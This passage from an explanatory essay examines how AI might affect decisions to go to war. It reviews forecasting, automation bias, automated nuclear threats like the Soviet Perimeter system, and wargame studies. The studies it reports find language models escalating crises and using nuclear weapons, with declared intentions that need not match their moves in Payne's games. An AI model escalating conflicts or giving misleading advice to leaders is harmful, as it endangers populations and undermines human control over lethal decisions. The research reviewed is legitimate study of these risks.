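Even an excellent forecaster might be unable to tell a leader who will win a war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even the best plan AGI could find would still be a gamble. Armies avoid being predictable, so no plan beats every response. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded, but the French and British could have surrounded the attackers if they had understood the plan a little sooner. Weisiger also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that enemies would find. He thinks leaders who accept these limits will have little reason to start a war over AGI.

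Uncertainty about who would win a war is harmless by itself, because states that agree on the odds can still settle. The danger comes from leaders who think victory is nearly certain. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, a forecast that conveyed the uncertainty accurately might help prevent war by leading both to lower their estimates.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings fears that AI will instead make leaders more confident. He thinks its speed and its use against command systems could persuade attackers that they can quickly remove the enemy's leaders. Besides the failed quick victories already mentioned, he cites the Korean War, in which first the North Koreans and then the Americans expected too much, and Vietnam, where American leaders thought helicopters and bombing would defeat the Viet Cong. An experiment led by Dominic Johnson in 2006 supports the general concern.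 People played national leaders in a simulated conflict, and those who overestimated how well they would do were more likely to attack.

The leaders O'Hanlon describes were overconfident about what a technology could do, and an independent forecast could correct that. But leaders who want a war can ignore the forecast or ask only about the first weeks. In 2003, an accurate prediction that Baghdad would fall within weeks would have encouraged the invasion of Iraq, even though forecasting the years of fighting that followed might have discouraged it.

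### Whether to hurry through the uncertain years

Sarah Kreps worries most about the uncertain period before AGI. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick move to AGI would shorten the dangerous period, provided governments could follow each other's progress.

Kreps imagines governments and companies building their own crisis simulators to help leaders foresee their rivals' reactions. She does not expect the United Nations to run a single AGI system for this purpose, but she imagines the builders agreeing on how to test their simulators and present the results. If the simulators produced similar results, rivals might share expectations without sharing secrets. Sophisticated analysis is already spreading to many more organisations, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy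 and AI, Part I* (2026). This could make rivals' estimates more alike even without an agreement.

Brundage considers speed itself dangerous. He says AI companies used to hold back some new models for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks to examine them. He also points out that the nuclear powers needed many years to develop stable deterrence and set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. If AI could change the balance of power within weeks, a government might attack on incomplete information because it thought it had no time to learn more.

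Halving the uncertain period makes war less likely only if moving faster less than doubles the yearly risk. Nobody can measure those risks, but Kreps's Cold War comparison fits Brundage's argument better than her own. The crises she mentions happened after nuclear weapons had arrived, and satellites, hotlines and treaties took years to make the rivalry safer. Her plan also depends on governments being fairly open about their AI, but a race gives them reasons to be secretive. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose ground to one that doesn't.

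## AI advice and automated threats in a crisis

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could play a direct part in the decision to fight. A *decision-support system* gives leaders predictions or recommendations, but people still decide. Under *automated self-defence*, a machine detects what looks like an attack and responds by itself, which could start a war.

Bad advice causes a war only if a leader follows it, but an automated response needs nobody's approval at the time, so a false alarm may be enough to start one. Erskine and Miller give the examples of rival countries' underwater or flying drones reacting to each other, and of automatic replies to cyberattacks.

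### What governments use now

Most military AI helps armed forces fight wars that leaders have already chosen. Maven, for example, helped American staff find targets in Iran. Many warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order, but these respond only to a weapon that is seconds away.

AI affects decisions about going to war mostly through intelligence agencies, which use it to collect and analyse information. Erskine and Miller report that a consultancy, Rhombus Power, and contractors working with American special forces have tested systems that predict enemy attacks. Militaries are also starting to use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for planning. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply models for American defence and intelligence work through partner companies. One partner, Scale AI, advertised its version of Meta's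 model for planning operations and understanding adversaries' weaknesses. Elbaum and Panter write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that the American government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action.

There is no public evidence that a president or prime minister has asked a language model whether to start a war. Erskine and Miller consider a more direct role for AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", because AI is spreading through other kinds of decision-making and states fear falling behind. Staff will probably use AI to draft the options a leader sees, but it is much less certain how much weight leaders would give its advice.

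### Language models in wargames

Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises to find out what the models would recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations started with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times.

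By the researchers' scoring, every model escalated at first and none de-escalated significantly later. The scoring is somewhat severe, because military posturing adds 4 points and a peaceful step removes only 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5 used them in only 0.2 per cent of its actions, but the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions per game, so nuclear actions averaged 1.2 a game. GPT-4-Base used them in 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it", but it had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

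Elbaum and Panter repeated the calm scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random cut it by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce escalation this much, a planner who wants an aggressive option can probably get one just as easily.

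*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts played a war game. Players advised an American president while small Chinese militia boats crowded an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers ran the game with 214 experts in 48 teams, and 80 times for each version they tried with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

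All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The discussions the models wrote for the players contained little real argument, so a leader who used such a model to hear both sides of a case would have learned little.

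In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100 in five scenarios, some similar to Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022. He set each of seven facts to high or low, which made 640 cases across the scenarios, and ran each case 100 times. The average score was 35. Strong public support at home raised it by 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by almost 10 points, and heavy military losses, economic damage and civilian deaths each lowered it by somewhat less. A closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for preventive war, mattered in only two of the five scenarios.

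Most of the other models Chupilkin tried gave the same two factors the most weight, but their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Because the chance of victory had such a large effect, an overconfident forecast could make a model's advice more warlike, just as it can mislead a leader.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack,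 the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the game escalated it to all-out war, because the game sometimes made moves more extreme to simulate accidents.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and never beat another model. When it faced a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the change.

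Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models separate questions instead of running a continuous game. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied which real country was making the decision. They asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended a threat. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so a leader who asked twice might well get different advice.

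League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their AI players to escalate as Payne's had, but at first the players did not. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border, and the players could make any move instead of choosing from a list. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. Each version had only a few runs, so the pattern could be partly luck.

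### Why the results differ

The figures are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. Payne reports the share of games that included a nuclear attack, and each game had about 31 moves. If each move had a 5 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 80 per cent of games would include at least one. His figure of 95 per cent therefore does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons nearly every time they had the option.

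| Experiment | Players' goals | Choice of moves | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Written for each country, some in conflict | List of 27 | Up to 0.2% of actions for models with safety training, about 7% without |
| Payne | Win a crisis against a rival leader | List of 30 | Used in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Implied by each scenario | List of five | Threatened or used in 8–23% of answers |
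| League and Dawson, first two versions | Players set their own | Free | Demonstrations only |
| League and Dawson, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Free | Used |

The players' goals seem to matter a great deal. Each of Payne's games ended with a clear winner, which gives a losing player a reason to try anything. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations in which the most common results were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining, and nuclear use usually stayed limited.

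These games may also understate the losses from using force, because an AI player can lose only the game, while a leader who starts a nuclear war could lose family, country and life. In the bargaining model, such an AI player has almost nothing to lose by fighting unless the rules penalize deaths. Rivera and colleagues note that older computer-assisted wargames also produced more nuclear use than games between people, possibly because the computers did not account for losses that are hard to measure.

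Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. League and Dawson quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think this text contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the goals of the game matter more. Both explanations could be right, since a model might have learned many ways to escalate but use them only when it has to win. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the same crisis hundreds of times with the same models, varying whether the models are given a set goal and whether they are given a list of moves.

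### Whether leaders would follow the advice

None of these experiments tested whether a leader would act on a model's advice. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that people bring professional experience and their own attitudes to risk to a wargame, and that researchers learn from both how and what they decide. A game between models contains none of this. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) suggests experimental wargames to study how decision-support AI might change a nuclear crisis, but this is difficult because the real systems are secret and some do not exist yet.

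*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too much. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Those without a computer aid missed about 3 per cent of important events, while those with a usually reliable aid missed about 40 per cent of the events it failed to report. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen. Investigators thought too much trust in the automated system was one of the causes.

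People's willingness to defer to AI can depend on how much they know about it. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If leaders are similar, a short briefing on AI could make them trust it more.

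A decision to go to war usually takes days or months and involves many advisers, so evidence from quick tasks may exaggerate the danger of deferring to AI. Leaders also reject advice they dislike, as Kennedy did when his advisers wanted an air strike on Cuba. Erskine and Miller worry that fluent language will lead people to believe a model has weighed the evidence and the morality of a war, and that leaders may use its advice to escape responsibility. A leader who already wants a war could also keep asking a model until its output supported one. Deference is most dangerous when there is little time to check, such as when a warning system reports incoming missiles.

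### Threats that carry themselves out

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two reasons why states are unlikely to let AI decide when to use nuclear weapons. An enemy could try to manipulate the data the system receives, and there have been no nuclear wars to train it on. But a state may want to automate its response because a person would hesitate.

Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO defends it. Because NATO could retaliate, it may think a Russian leader is bluffing. A machine programmed to launch if NATO intervened would do so however disastrous the result. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares automating the threat to a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the car. The other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash, but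 he will only know this if he sees the wheel go and believes there is no spare.

The nearest real example of an automated threat is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which became operational in the 1980s. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. It may still exist in some form.

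Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the officer still had to decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that its purpose was defensive, since it was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. It could have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders sure of retaliation had less need to fire at the first warning. But the Soviet Union kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could not have made Soviet threats more believable.

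### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the Estonian case on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of the British Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his forces in Estonia. He keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

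| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia carries it out | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for NATO military action | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

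In the first public sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one. The description of the automated threat in that study stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the other two studies, which may be why the effect on support for action in the second public sample was too small to distinguish from chance.

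The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because each politician read both versions.

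The experiment probably overstates how well such a threat would work, because participants knew that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, NATO would have to work out whether Russia had given up control or only claimed to have done so. Even though participants were certain of this, automation changed opinion only modestly, and between 42 and 47 per cent of the first public sample still supported military action.

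### Credibility and the risk of accidents

An automated threat can be more believable and still not be worth making. In the earlier auction example, a state values the stake at 50 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If its machine is certain to launch when the rival defies the threat, the threat is worth making only if the state is more than 95 per cent sure that the rival will back down. The state could keep a way to stop the machine, but a rival that suspected this would doubt the threat as much as it would without the machine.

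The machine could also launch by mistake. Suppose its sensors give a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Over a 20-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2 per cent. Multiplying that chance by the loss from a nuclear war gives an expected loss of 20, which is two-fifths of the stake's value.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, decided that the report was a computer error, and did not pass it on. If a real attack comes once in 100,000 days and a false alarm once in 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real. A person can take this into account, and designers could build the same caution into a machine. But a machine that waits for more evidence is slower to retaliate, and an enemy may destroy it first.

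Automation can also weaken a threat. Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a threat works only if the rival believes that complying will keep it safe. If nobody can stop the automated system, or the rival fears an accidental launch, backing down offers less protection and the rival has more reason to attack the launch system first. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI systems that deal with each other. Rigid commitments are most dangerous when both sides make them at once, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels.

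Some analysts still see a defensive use for automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter because new missiles may leave a president too little time to respond. This argument is strongest for a state that doubts its leaders or communications would survive an attack. A state with submarines at sea and reliable orders for their crews can retaliate later, so it has little reason to accept the extra risk of an accident.

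### Promises to keep people in control

Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine, including Russia but not Israel or North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, write that Russia has not made the kind of commitment that the United States, China, Britain and France have. The disagreement may be about how specific a statement must be to count as a commitment. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

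These promises are easy to make, since few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and they may discourage officials from proposing it. But a rival can't easily check them, because the difference between a system that advises an officer and one that launches by itself may be a few lines of software. They also don't cover AI that detects an attack, estimates its size or recommends a response. Perimeter would arguably have met a promise of human control, because an officer in a bunker would have made the final decision, even though he would have been cut off from his government and had little to go on except the system's output.
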